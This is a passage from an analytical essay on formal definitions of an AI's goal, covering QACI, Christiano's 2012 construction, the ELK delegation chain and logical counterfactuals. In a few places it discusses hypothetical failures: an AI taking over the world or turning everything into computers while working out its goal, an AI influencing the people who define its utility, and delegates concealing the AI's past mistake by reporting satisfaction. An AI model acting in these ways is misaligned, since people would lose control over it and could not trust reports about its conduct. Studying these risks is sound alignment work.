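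Only simplicity penalises such a pair significantly. The pair resembles the hypothesis in which Ana replies "spend it all" whenever the file contains a question about a fund, except that the strange clause is in g instead of the laws. The penalty is reassuring if the plain pair is among the simplest to begin with. There are at most 2^k clauses of k bits, and adding one reduces the plain pair's weight by a factor of 4^k, so all the pairs that add a clause of 20 bits or more together have at most about two millionths of the plain pair's weight. But that calculation covers only rivals that add something to the plain pair. A plain pair for a real laptop needs a long description of how physics encodes memory. Some quite different pair could be shorter, and nobody has proved that no such pair exists.

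### A lawful alternative to surgery

On its own, g resembles surgery, since it takes a real world-state, changes the file and puts everything else back. Surgery allows a small violation of physical law, but under SimilarPasts, a rebuilt state adds nothing to the score if it could not have followed from any shared past. This is an inference from the formula, but *QACI the problem of blob location* suggests something similar, that if the file is quantum-random, inserting another string might just mean finding the branch of a many-worlds universe in which the file contained that string.

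This is why it matters that the original file is random. A quantum device was exactly as likely to produce the fund question as the digits Ana received, so every string is an equally natural alternative to the real one. If the file had contained her colleague's holiday photographs, a different file would usually require a different holiday, and most strings would not correspond to any holiday.

Suppose the device produced Ana's digits the day before, and the computer then copied them to the laptop and the server. A pair that replaces only the laptop's copy at 09:00 gives a state in which the two copies differ. The laws might allow that through a series of memory errors, but it would be far less likely than a different draw the day before. A pair that changes both copies would score much better on SimilarPasts, and under that pair Ana would find the fund question in the backup as well. The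 contradiction that surgery created would disappear, and her past would be the real one up to the draw.

A world-state contains much more than two copies, though. The draw also affects electrons in the device and the heat it gives off, and all these traces have to fit the new string. To make them fit, τ could describe the world just before the draw, along with the result of every other random event since, and g could then change the draw and run the laws forward. That pair would score very well on SimilarPasts but be penalized for its running time. Another pair might locate the digits at the moment they appeared, when almost nothing else depended on them. Leake and Persson have not shown which kind of pair has the most weight. The choice may not matter much to Ana if the pairs differ only in traces she would never notice.

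This argument depends on chance. In a deterministic universe, the file could only have contained the string it really did at that moment. Every other term in the average would be zero, and SimilarPasts would no longer distinguish between pairs that reproduce the real state. Leake and Persson's candidate universes run on a quantum machine, so they allow different outcomes.

But Leake and Persson's calculation of the future on that machine seems to contain a mistake. To find how much a state ω belongs to the future of an earlier state p, they multiply the probability that the universe is in p after some number of steps by the probability that it is in ω after some larger number. They calculate both from the beginning of the universe, so the path to ω does not have to pass through p, and a state on one branch can count as the past of a state on another. In the last row of the table of histories,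 an earlier state in which the person was 00 would count as a past of 10|11 just as much as one in which she was 11, and the plain pair and the rival would get the same score.

The obvious repair is to use the probability of going from p to ω. Without it, the "future" of a world in which Ana received the fund question also includes later states in which she received something else. Even with this repair, a rebuilt state that the universe never reaches has no future, so plain surgery on it would produce no answer. Leake expresses limited confidence in how the formalism's representation of physics is put together, and asks for help from people who know more about it.

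### From a location to a distribution of answers

Once Loc has an insertion function for the file, the formula writes the question q′ into the world and searches the future of the resulting state for a reply. An earlier design in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* located Ana's real reply as well as the real file, then read the hypothetical reply "in the same way" from the altered world. A program that found her real reply at a certain place on the disk would look in the same place after the change, and would return garbage if she had saved her new reply elsewhere. The 2023 version searches for the reply from scratch. To make the reply recognisable, Ana attaches a signature that depends on both the reply and the question.

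For every possible reply π, the formula runs Loc on the signed version of π and adds up the weights of all the places where Loc finds it. The result is a distribution over replies, whose total is usually far below one because even the correct programs have small weights. Leake prefers this to keeping only the top reply, because the next calculation can then skip replies that make no sense. Replies must be mathematics in an agreed formal language. If a number is required, "1+2" gives 3 and "hello" gives nothing. At the top level, the reply must be a function that scores the AI's actions between 0 and 1.

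The weights in this distribution are not the probabilities of Ana giving each reply, partly because Loc gives more weight to early replies. If two states are equally probable, a reply she sends after one hour has about 64 times the weight of one she sends after eight, because the weight falls roughly with the square of the time. This works against the designers' purpose in giving her the whole day, which was to let her think.

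Another reason is that, for each pair of programs, Loc keeps only the most heavily weighted state, or states if there is an exact tie. Suppose Ana would say "equal shares" in 90% of cases, spread over 900 slightly different world-states with about 0.1% each, and "everything to the present" in the other 10%, all in one state. Loc counts only the heaviest state for each reply, so "everything to the present" gets 10% and "equal shares" gets about 0.1%. Real replies would be spread over far more states, so the result could depend on microscopic details that have nothing to do with Ana's views.

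A simple change would be to add up all the states at the earliest time when the reply appears. This should still favour replies that come before any later copies, while giving common replies more weight than rare ones. The preference for quick replies would remain unless the designers also fixed when she must reply.

After each search, the formula rescales the scoring functions so that their weights sum to one for that location of the question. Leake and Persson do this so that a location doesn't lose influence just because its answer is hard to find. But rescaling also raises the influence of a crude rival that scrambles Ana's brain along with the file, so that she never replies. The search would find almost nothing for this rival, so without rescaling it would have very little influence. With rescaling, whatever traces the search does find get the full weight of that location. The formula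 therefore relies almost entirely on the search for the question to exclude bad pairs.

Finally, the formula combines the scoring functions from all the hypotheses and locations. The simplest version averages them. No function can give a score above 1, so one from a mistaken location can't dominate the average with an enormous score. Ana can also request further queries in her reply, which allows a single day to lead to a long period of reflection.

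### Noise, clouds and pointers

*QACI the problem of blob location* distinguishes "naive" mistakes, where inserting a new string gives a garbled result, from cases where somebody has deliberately planted a false location. For naive mistakes, Leake hopes the good locations will outweigh the noise once the formula averages everything. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* lists as a possible failure that garbage results are so numerous they drown out the correct ones. It also warns that details of how the formalism encodes Turing machines could affect the scores.

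The hope is reasonable for random mistakes. If garbled replies raise and lower the score of each action about equally often, they shouldn't change the ranking much. But a pair that rebuilds a healthy Ana with different opinions makes a systematic mistake. Her replies are valid mathematics and are all biased in the same direction, so averaging does not remove the error. Asking her to compare two actions in both orders, as *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes, would cancel some errors in reading the reply, but it would not reveal that the replies came from someone else.

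*Why are counterfactuals elusive?* raises the more general objection that everyday concepts, like the variables in causal models, often match no definite part of physics. If someone replaces a cube of air with a rainy cloud, the people below see a cloud appear from nowhere and panic, which is not what anyone means by "if it had been cloudy". Sometimes one can add the cloud when nobody is looking, but for most concepts there are several ways to make the change physically, and perhaps none of them matches the intended meaning.

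QACI avoids part of this objection by changing a file instead of a cloud. In a discussion under *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, a defender of the plan argues that data causally connected to a human is an easier target than a physical concept such as "diamond", which has to keep its meaning whatever physics turns out to be. A file has exact content, and a computer can hold any other string of the same length in its place. The "nobody is looking" solution is also available far more often, since a program can find the file before anyone has opened it. The objection still applies to the rest of the world-state, because "everything else" is whatever f puts into τ, and the four-bit rival shows how much can change while τ stays the same.

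The objection that no AI could calculate the formula applies to any formal goal, and the answer is always that the AI only needs to estimate it. Leake points out that people already make such estimates. Nobody needs to simulate the universe from the big bang to judge whether a boy in the next room is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) adds that if the definition leads to a person's values, a sufficiently capable AI would find a quicker way to work out what they are.

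This reply deals with computation, but it makes the choice of weights more important. *The formal goal is a pointer* also says that an AI whose goal failed to point to human values would notice the failure and pursue the goal it had anyway. If a rival pair had most of the weight, a more capable AI would be better at serving the wrong Ana. However, one reader of the dialogue suggests that the plan would not start working until the AI was strongly superintelligent, and a commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asks what would prevent a catastrophic mistake before the AI understood its goal. The essay's author suggests adapting a "Hippocratic principle", which would have the AI avoid doing harm while it is still uncertain, but does not say how to write it into QACI.

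The formula also never identifies Ana. It locates a file and a signed reply, and she matters only because she reads the file and writes the reply. If she fell ill at noon and Ben used her laptop to answer the question, the goal would treat Ben's signed reply as hers.

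## Moving a model of the person into a constructed setting

QACI changes Ana's file without ever identifying Ana, whereas Christiano's 2012 construction first defines her as a mathematical function fitted to recordings of her brain, then gives that function any input the designers choose. This model of Ana is consulted in a setting that exists only in the definition, so nobody has to rewrite a physical state, but the designers have to trust the model to behave like Ana in circumstances she has never been in.

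### From brain recordings to a number

Christiano announced the construction in *formalizing value extrapolation* and worked through many of the details with readers in the discussion below it. He calls the model of the person H, the setting T and the resulting utility U.

To obtain H, the designers scan a volunteer's brain and record what she sees and does. The definition then searches by brute force for the simplest program that explains the recordings. One standard way to make "simplest" exact is to choose the program p that minimises

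L(p) + L(y | p, x),

where L(p) is the length of the program in bits, x is the recorded input, y is the recorded output, and L(y | p, x) is the number of bits needed to correct the program's predictions of y. A longer program wins only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds in length.

T is a precise description of a computer with unlimited speed and memory. T could be a Turing machine with an input tape or a version of Python with no memory limit. The model outputs a command, T computes the result, and the result becomes the model's next input. H and T are fixed functions, so together they determine the whole exchange, however long it lasts.

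If the model ran a program that never stops, she would wait forever and U would be undefined. T could cut off anything that takes more than, say, a million years, but Christiano wants her eventually to run calculations of any length, which rules out a fixed limit. He accepts that T cannot fully protect against this problem. One reader suggested keeping the limit and adding an instruction that reports, in a single step, whether a given program ever stops. No real computer can do this for every program, but nobody has to build T. However, the instruction would make U harder for an AI to reason about.

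The modelled person starts alone with the computer. Christiano expects her to first create a pleasant environment and a community to work with, made up of copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. One reader thought this far too hard for one person, because she would have to build and organise a society while preventing her values from drifting.

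At the end, the process outputs U. Christiano meant U to be a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible, though another reader took it to be a function that scores descriptions of the universe between 0 and 1. The AI can affect this number even though it is defined by fixed mathematics, because the AI's own program is also a piece of mathematics and the people in T can work out what it does. They might output 1 if they calculate that the AI reserves half of Ana's fund for future people, and 0 if it spends everything. An AI that understood this would reserve half. Christiano hoped that a bare number would let the people in T control the AI in detail, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different kind of agent. But by working out what the AI does, they might also let it influence them.

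### A world without Ben or the backup

Using a constructed setting avoids most of the problems with rewriting a file. The question can be any length, and the designers don't have to locate a file. The model can't find the original digits on a server, because there is no server. The definition reads the reply directly from H's output, so it can't pick up Ben's reply by mistake.

But the designers have also discarded everything Ana relies on to think. One reader asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped and locked in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. The reader argued that after ten years the prisoner might give the wrong answer out of spite, and that a simulated prisoner would feel the same. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would let the person make her surroundings extremely pleasant. The reader then worried that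 she might enjoy them and put off the question indefinitely.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a more practical difficulty. Its author thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, and a model of her that only reads and types can do neither. To let her walk, the designers would have to include her legs and sense of balance in H, and the setting would have to include simulated ground.

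She would also realise that she is hypothetical, since no real computer is infinitely powerful. Christiano said that discovering this about himself would change his views about the moral importance of people in hypothetical situations. A related problem arises if Ana's values are partly selfish. When the model says "what is good for me", "me" refers to the model rather than the physical Ana, so the model might direct the AI to benefit the people in T. The reader who pointed this out thought that other forms of indirect normativity have the same problem.

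*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes a danger that comes with unlimited computing power. A search for the possible world that a judge would rate highest may find a "marketing world", which is optimised to appeal to the judge and may be terrible in every other way. Suppose one candidate world in a trillion would impress Ana more than any good world could. If she looks at a thousand candidates, she will almost certainly not see such a world. If a search in T covers 10^15 candidates to find her favourite, about a thousand of them will be marketing worlds, and the search will pick one of those. The people in T could avoid such searches, but only if they recognised the danger before running one.

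### Questions unlike any in the recordings

The recordings cover only ordinary life, but the goal depends on how H behaves in T. In a toy version, each situation has three bits, and the first is 0 in ordinary life and 1 in the constructed setting. The recordings cover 000, 001, 010 and 011, and Ana's answer always equals the last bit. The rules "answer with the last bit" and "answer with the last bit xor the first bit" both fit these recordings, but they give different answers in all four situations that begin with 1. The search picks the first rule because it is shorter. If Ana actually follows the second, H is wrong in every situation the goal depends on.

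The preference for simpler hypotheses helped the designers earlier, because it counted against the rival hypothesis, which added a strange clause about the fund to the ordinary laws of physics. Here the same preference can exclude real features of Ana's character. Suppose a feature takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves half a bit of correction each time it matters. H will include it only if the recordings contain more than 2,000 such occasions. A separate rule for how she reacts to ten years of solitude would save nothing in a month of recordings, so the search would leave it out.

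The best answer to this worry is that H may not contain separate rules for her habits. The same neurons produce her reaction to a dull meeting and her reaction to solitude. If the shortest explanation of the recordings is a wiring diagram with laws for how neurons behave, it also covers her reaction to solitude without any added length. This is why brain scans are much better data than a transcript of her replies. Christiano has also argued that the fragility of minds makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong simulation soon makes bad predictions and observations quickly rule it out.

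That argument is convincing for errors that show up within the recorded period. It is weaker for slow processes, such as how her memories change over decades. A month of scans contains little information about these, so two models could predict the month equally well and still differ greatly on them. The designers can therefore be much more confident of what H would say about the fund after an afternoon than after a century.

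### What else the simplest program describes

The search looks for a model that explains the recordings, which depend on the equipment as well as on Ana. Suppose a fault garbles 1% of 10,000 recorded replies, always those that contain a particular word. A model of Ana alone would need about 800 bits just to mark which replies were garbled. If the fault can be described in 100 bits, a model of Ana plus the fault is shorter. H would then garble any reply about the fund that contained the word.

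*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on training an AI to reveal what it knows, describes a similar problem. If people make systematic mistakes when they label the training data, a model that predicts what a person would say fits the data better than one that reports the truth. Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies, including checking or discarding surprising data points that have an unusually large effect on what the model learns. They also note that a learner that needs only 10,000 examples to find the right model can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The designers of H could clean their recordings in similar ways. They could also describe the scanner themselves and search only for the part that is Ana, though they would then have to decide where the scanner ends and Ana begins.

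The shortest program might also contain far more than a scanner. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, considered the possibility that a deterministic universe has a short description. The best specification of a person could then be the whole universe plus a pointer to that person. Pointing to one place and time in the observable universe takes fewer than 1,000 bits, even at the smallest scales in physics, while listing the connections in Ana's brain would probably take trillions. If H is this kind of program, giving Ana a new input means changing something inside that universe, which brings back all the problems of rewriting a file. This program's advantage is less clear if the laws of physics involve chance, because it would also have to encode the random events that produced this particular Ana.

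Another possible program describes a more powerful agent that simulates Ana and can alter what she sees. The designers could exclude both programs by searching only among networks of neurons of roughly the right size. Their definition of a person would then depend on neuroscience, but that seems less risky than letting it depend on program length.

### Whether an AI could use the definition

No AI could run the search for H or the exchange with T, but as with other formal goals, it would only need to estimate the result. Christiano argued that people can already form sensible beliefs about U. They can tell, for example, that U would probably be low if the AI tortured anyone. An AI that can follow any reasoning people can follow would reach the same conclusion.

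One reader challenged this with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from data that nobody can feasibly recover from the string. Suppose the designers give the AI a hash of the brain scans instead of the scans, and the definition of H begins with a brute-force search that recovers them. H and U are unchanged. People still expect torture to score badly, because they know the data came from a human. But an AI that has only the formula and can't break the hash can't learn anything about humans from it, so the belief about torture must come from something other than the formula.

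Christiano replied that the AI could notice how well humans predict one another, and then copy their methods or ask them. The reader answered that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and that nobody knows how to define "torture" formally to discuss it. Language models have since weakened this objection, because they learn about people from text and can discuss torture without a formal definition.

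To connect this knowledge to H, the AI would still have to infer that the recordings came from Ana, that the simplest program explaining them behaves as she does, and that the program continues to do so in T. Christiano was unsure about one part, in which the AI draws mathematical conclusions from the assumption that its environment is a typical sample from a simplicity prior.

A related worry was that the AI might destroy the world while working out what it should value. If calculating U more accurately takes more computers, an AI that knows nothing else about U has a reason to turn everything into computers. One reader replied that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world would probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This reply depends on the AI learning the basics of human values before it becomes powerful, which the definition does not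 ensure.

### Staying closer to real people

*Implementing our considered judgment*, which came between the 2012 construction and the 2021 report, describes a program that answers questions by predicting what a real person would say. For each question, there is a 1% chance that the program asks her instead, and it can't predict when this will happen. If it handled 5,000 questions, she would answer about 50 herself. A predictor that was wrong about a tenth of the questions would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 50 checks. H can't be tested this way, because nobody can ask Ana what she would say after a century in T.

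Christiano later gave two reasons for moving away from the 2012 definition. The main one was that an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about anything so abstract. He was also concerned, though less so, that the definition relies on hypothetical people very unlike real people. These hypothetical people might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

The 2021 version uses the kinds of questions discussed in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano and colleagues hope an AI can learn to answer honestly. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond, and the diamond's owners want to know whether it is still there or somebody has tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues think honest answers to even narrow questions like this may be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI.

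The definition uses a chain of delegation. Ana can't judge the distant future, but she can say which possible near-future people she would trust to decide for her, such as herself next month after she has read about pensions and talked to Ben. Those people choose their own delegates, and so on. Each delegation is a small step, and people later in the chain understand enough to judge outcomes that Ana can't. They all live in possible futures of the real world, where the AI is protecting them. The AI has to predict what they would say, but it needs to predict the future anyway to be effective.

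Christiano would ideally ask each person in the chain only what they want to happen in their own future. If the AI spent the whole fund early, it would reach futures where people want things it can no longer provide, and those futures would count against spending the fund that way. Nobody in the chain would have reason to think they were a hypothetical person responsible for the AI's goal. The model in T would realise almost at once that it was in that position, and so would a QACI user who finds a readable question.

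The choice of conditions still matters. Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that guards against manipulation by comparing what people would conclude in many situations and trusting the typical result. If those situations include many different atmospheres, and most of them slowly drive people mad, then going mad would look like the proper outcome of deliberation. They would therefore let the AI favour conditions like those humans are adapted to, but not whatever happens by default, since that could include manipulation by other AIs. By this standard, living alone with an infinite computer is a very poor setting.

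A participant in *how is arc planning to use elk*, a discussion of the Alignment Research Center's plans for the report's ideas, adds that people should decide when and how AI joins their deliberation, rather than leave this to competitive pressure.

One objection to the delegation chain is that it may lead to people in very unlikely futures, and an AI can become powerful without being able to predict those futures. Christiano replied that he would delegate only to people very similar to those who will actually exist, and that the AI could reason about them in general terms without predicting their exact words.

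Christiano was less confident about a problem with their motives. People late in the chain might realise that the AI made a serious mistake long ago. If they report it, the goal will favour a different future, in which they never exist, so they may prefer to say they are satisfied. More generally, people may look for signs that a possible future is their own and rate it above the alternatives. He didn't think it was clear how to deal with this.

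### Predicting named individuals

Researchers can already test how well AI predicts a particular person's answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had language models answer survey questions in each person's place. The original version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports direct agreement on 150 questions from the General Social Survey:

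| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

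The model with both interview and survey data closes about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency. So it captures a good deal about the individual, even though Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped closely with the interview or with other survey items. The same data did not help with five economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for always predicting the average choice and 0.21 for the participants' own retest. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how those values translate into behaviour when incentives change. The fund question is also about dividing money, so the failure on the games matters more for Ana's case than an equally large failure on personality questions would.

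These results support the 2021 version's assumption that AI can predict ordinary people in ordinary situations, at least when they answer surveys. They provide much less evidence about long reflection. A survey answer takes seconds, and the retest measures whether an opinion stays the same for two weeks, not how it would change after years of argument. Small errors could also accumulate, because each conclusion affects what the person considers next. If a model had a 99.9% chance of predicting each step in a chain of thought correctly, and every error changed the outcome, it would predict all 1,000 steps of a long chain correctly only 37% of the time. Some errors would probably correct themselves, as they do when people argue with one another, but no survey measures how many. To find out, researchers would need the real person's conclusion after the same long reflection. The designers consult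 a hypothetical person because they can't get that conclusion.

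## Logical counterfactuals: treating the person as a program

A program that always finishes has an output for every input, including inputs that nobody ever gives it. Suppose such a program, H, represents Ana, and let q be the file of random digits and q′ the fund question. The designers can then define what she would have replied as H(q′), without rewriting her file or imagining a different past. Christiano's 2012 construction relies on H(q′) having a definite value even if nobody computes it. But some goals depend on more than her reply, and they require the much stranger supposition that H returns something it does not return.

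### A new input or a false output

A calculator that adds 6288 and 1048 shows 7336. What it would show for 6288 + 1049 is an ordinary question, and the answer is 7337. Asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337 supposes a mathematical falsehood. Similarly, if H(q′) is "equal shares", that is a mathematical fact about H. Supposing that H returns "everything to the present" for q′ is then a logical counterfactual, because there is no possible world in which it does.

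The designers need a logical counterfactual if the goal depends on what difference Ana's choice makes, but not if they only want her reply and can isolate her as a program that takes the question as input. Suppose they don't trust what people write about their values and want the AI to infer Ana's values from what she gives up. Her choice of "equal shares" is better evidence that she cares about future people if the other reply would have earned her a promotion. To use this evidence, the goal has to define what would have happened if H had returned the other reply. PreDCA requires something similar for the policies that a person did not follow, and Kosoy has developed separate mathematics for this.

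An AI has the same difficulty when it compares its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that a deterministic program in a deterministic environment will take exactly one action. To evaluate any other action, the program has to work out what would happen if it did something it doesn't do. Most research on logical counterfactuals concerns this case, but much of it also applies to an AI that studies Ana from outside.

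### Why a false output implies too much

In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Once the AI has proved that H(q′) is "equal shares", it can prove that if H had returned "everything to the present", Ana would have won a promotion, and also that she would have lost her job.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always outputs "Low" in an environment that gives a reward of 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". A procedure searches for the output that provably leads to the best result. Because the program never outputs "Medium", the procedure can prove that "Medium" would lead to a reward of 3, and if it checks "Medium" first, it recommends "Medium".

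A procedure that evaluates itself can avoid this problem, at least if it can search all possible proofs. If it could prove that it never chooses a certain policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best result, and would therefore choose it. So no such proof can exist unless arithmetic is inconsistent. This argument doesn't apply when an AI evaluates Ana, because she doesn't give a different reply whenever the AI proves what she will say.

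*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the five-and-ten problem to show that self-evaluation can also go wrong when the search is limited. An agent that wants only money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

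It seems obvious that the agent will take the ten. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of P is also true, as a conditional whose "if" part is false.
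4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the two pieces of code.
5. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
6. So there is a proof of P. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.

Every step of this proof is correct. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true as a material conditional, but only because the agent takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. The agent could instead act on the shortest proofs about its options, which works here because the non-spurious proof is very short. However, that proof gets longer as the universe becomes harder to predict, while the spurious one hardly does.

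Being uncertain about the output does not solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because it would then be malfunctioning. If the AI is 99.9% sure that Ana would reply "equal shares", the remaining 0.1% may consist mostly of cases where she misread the question or was ill. Conditioning on the other reply would then mostly describe what happens in those cases, which is the same fault backtracking had.

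### Worlds where mathematics is false

The agent in the five-and-ten problem uses the "if" of logic where it needs the "if" of "what would happen if". Philosophers have tried to define the second kind of "if" for impossible suppositions, and they call the resulting conditionals counterpossibles. On the standard account, every counterpossible is true, because there is no possible world where the supposition holds and the consequence fails. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) rejects this account. Squaring the circle is impossible, so the account makes it true that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, which seems false.

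Berto and colleagues add impossible worlds to the possible ones so that a counterpossible can be false. At a possible world, the truth of "A and B" depends on the truth of A and of B, but at an impossible world the model assigns a truth value to each sentence directly, so "A and B" can be true while A is false. A counterpossible is false if its consequence fails in some relevant impossible world.

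This freedom makes it hard to draw conclusions from a supposition. Berto and colleagues give up the rule that whatever follows logically from a supposition's consequences is also one of its consequences, because with that rule any contradiction would imply every other. They also don't allow swapping one name for another name of the same thing inside a counterpossible. Suppose the company's model of Ana runs H. The designers would want to conclude that if H had returned "everything to the present", the model would have predicted it. That inference uses both restricted moves, so it holds only if somebody has chosen the relevant impossible worlds to make it hold.

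Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, limit the disorder by dividing impossible worlds into two kinds. In the first, a necessary truth about the nature of things fails but classical logic still holds, so people can reason that gold would still be a metal if it had atomic number 50. In the second, logic itself fails and truth values are arbitrary. A false output of H might belong in the first kind, since "H returns 'everything to the present'" contradicts the rules of arithmetic rather than itself. Some rule of arithmetic would then have to fail, but Huang and Wen's system contains no arithmetic, so it doesn't determine which one. Both accounts allow some counterpossibles to be true and others false. But a formal goal also needs a rule that selects the relevant worlds, and the designers would have to write it.

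### Reasoning before the output is known

An AI that has not yet worked out H(q′) can treat both replies as open possibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that mathematicians comfortably consider what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* turns this into a definition, under which a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if and only if it is consistent with what the agent knows. This definition may suit an agent making a decision, but it doesn't suit a formal goal, because the goal's content should not depend on how much the AI has calculated. Once the AI worked out Ana's reply, supposing that she gave the other one would become invalid.

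Uncertainty also fails to prevent spurious counterfactuals. Logical induction assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements by simulating a market where traders bet on them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that relies on such a market and faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get very little if it takes the ten. The agent therefore takes the five, which voids the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. A reader replied that the agent would take the ten if the market had to respect everything already proved, but the problem remains when nobody can prove what each action leads to, and logical induction is meant for those cases.

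Garrabrant's agent can gather evidence by occasionally taking each action at random, but this may not show what would happen if the agent took the action as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might fail to predict a theft that results from a random choice, so stealing could look profitable, although the interviewer would never hire an applicant whose policy was to steal. Nobody can go back and make Ana reply at random, and doing so would change what she types without changing the opinions that the company's model predicts.

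Even perfect probabilities would not determine what to hold fixed, just as the laws of the lamp world did not. For ordinary events, causal knowledge can determine it. If a person guesses "heads" and a coin lands tails, we know that a different guess would not have changed how the coin landed. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* points out that nobody has formalised an equivalent of this knowledge for mathematical facts.

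### Subjunctive dependence

Functional decision theory assumes the missing structure. An agent using it considers what would happen if its decision-making function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if neither has affected the other. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colors have no such connection.

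To suppose that the function has a different output, the agent changes everything that depends on the function and holds everything else fixed. Formally, this applies Pearl's do-operator to a mathematical fact instead of a physical event, written do(H(q′) = "everything to the present"). This requires a graph of what depends on H(q′), which Yudkowsky and Soares take as given. They say that working out how to find the graph is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

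In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that the right graph exists. He argues that the laws of nature rest on mathematics, so the closest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 might have no atoms in it. The do-operator avoids this problem because it changes only what the graph connects to the false output. But the result then depends entirely on the graph, and if the graph's author leaves out a connection, the definition leaves it out too.

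Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises a problem with the probabilities. If the AI remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that H returns "equal shares", it can't coherently suppose that H returns something else. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, replies that the supposition can change the meaning of the agent's terms, while the theorist's own probability rules keep their usual meaning. This seems to resolve the incoherence, but it leaves open which changes of meaning are reasonable, and Kocurek accepts that this depends on context.

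Schwarz also asks whether the function's outputs for other inputs stay the same. Suppose Ana would reply "equal shares" to "How should we split the fund across generations?" and to "How should we divide the fund between generations?" If the counterfactual changes her reply to only one of these questions, it describes a person whose view of future people depends on the wording. If it changes both replies, the designers have to decide how much her other opinions change too.

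Schwarz suggests supposing that the agent is the kind of agent who makes the other choice, which contradicts no mathematics. Kocurek develops a similar idea. "Ana's program" can refer to whatever program she runs in each possible world, and in some worlds her program returns "everything to the present". Kocurek thinks this reading suits most people, who don't know what program they run. For the designers, however, it brings back the problem with backtracking, because an Ana who runs a different program has different opinions and probably a different past.

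### Which program is Ana?

Evaluating H on a new question avoids all these difficulties, but it gives the right reply only if H is the right program, and many programs match Ana's observed behaviour. If there are 100 yes-or-no questions and she has answered 40 of them, 2^60 different functions (about a billion billion) match every answer she gave. A program that ignores its input and always returns the message she actually sent at 17:00 also matches her behaviour that day, but given the fund question, it returns her reply to the random digits. Fitting the simplest program to recordings of her brain excludes most of these candidates, though that method has its own risks.

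Even a complete physical description of Ana, which would contain far more than her behaviour, would not determine a single program, because the program also depends on how one reads the physical states. Suppose a circuit outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. The circuit computes "and" if high means 1, but "or" if high means 0. MacAskill gives the example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours does not. It might compute the negative of each sum, or compute the same sums as ours and use the minus sign for positive numbers. He concludes that without an interpretation of its inputs and outputs, there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs.

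This problem is less serious for Ana's replies than for her thoughts, because the designers can fix the meaning of her input and output by specifying how the file and the outbox encode text. They still have to decide where the program begins and ends.

| What H includes | Its input | What happens with the fund question |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's brain and body from 09:00 | Everything she sees and hears until 17:00 | The designers must also define what Ben, the laptop and the printer do in response to her |
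| Ana and her whole office from 09:00, including the server | The file on her laptop | She may find the digits in the backup and write to the IT department |
| Ana from birth | Everything she has ever experienced | The designers must choose a life that leads up to the question |

If the program is Ana's brain and body, the designers can't simply replace the digits in a recording of her day, because after reading the question she might ask Ben what he thinks, and the recording contains no answer from him. Including the office in the program solves this, but gives the same result as surgery on the laptop at 09:00. If the program starts at her birth, the designers must again choose between keeping her real past and changing it. Once they have filled in the missing parts, physics determines each program's output, but not which program is Ana.

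### The company's model

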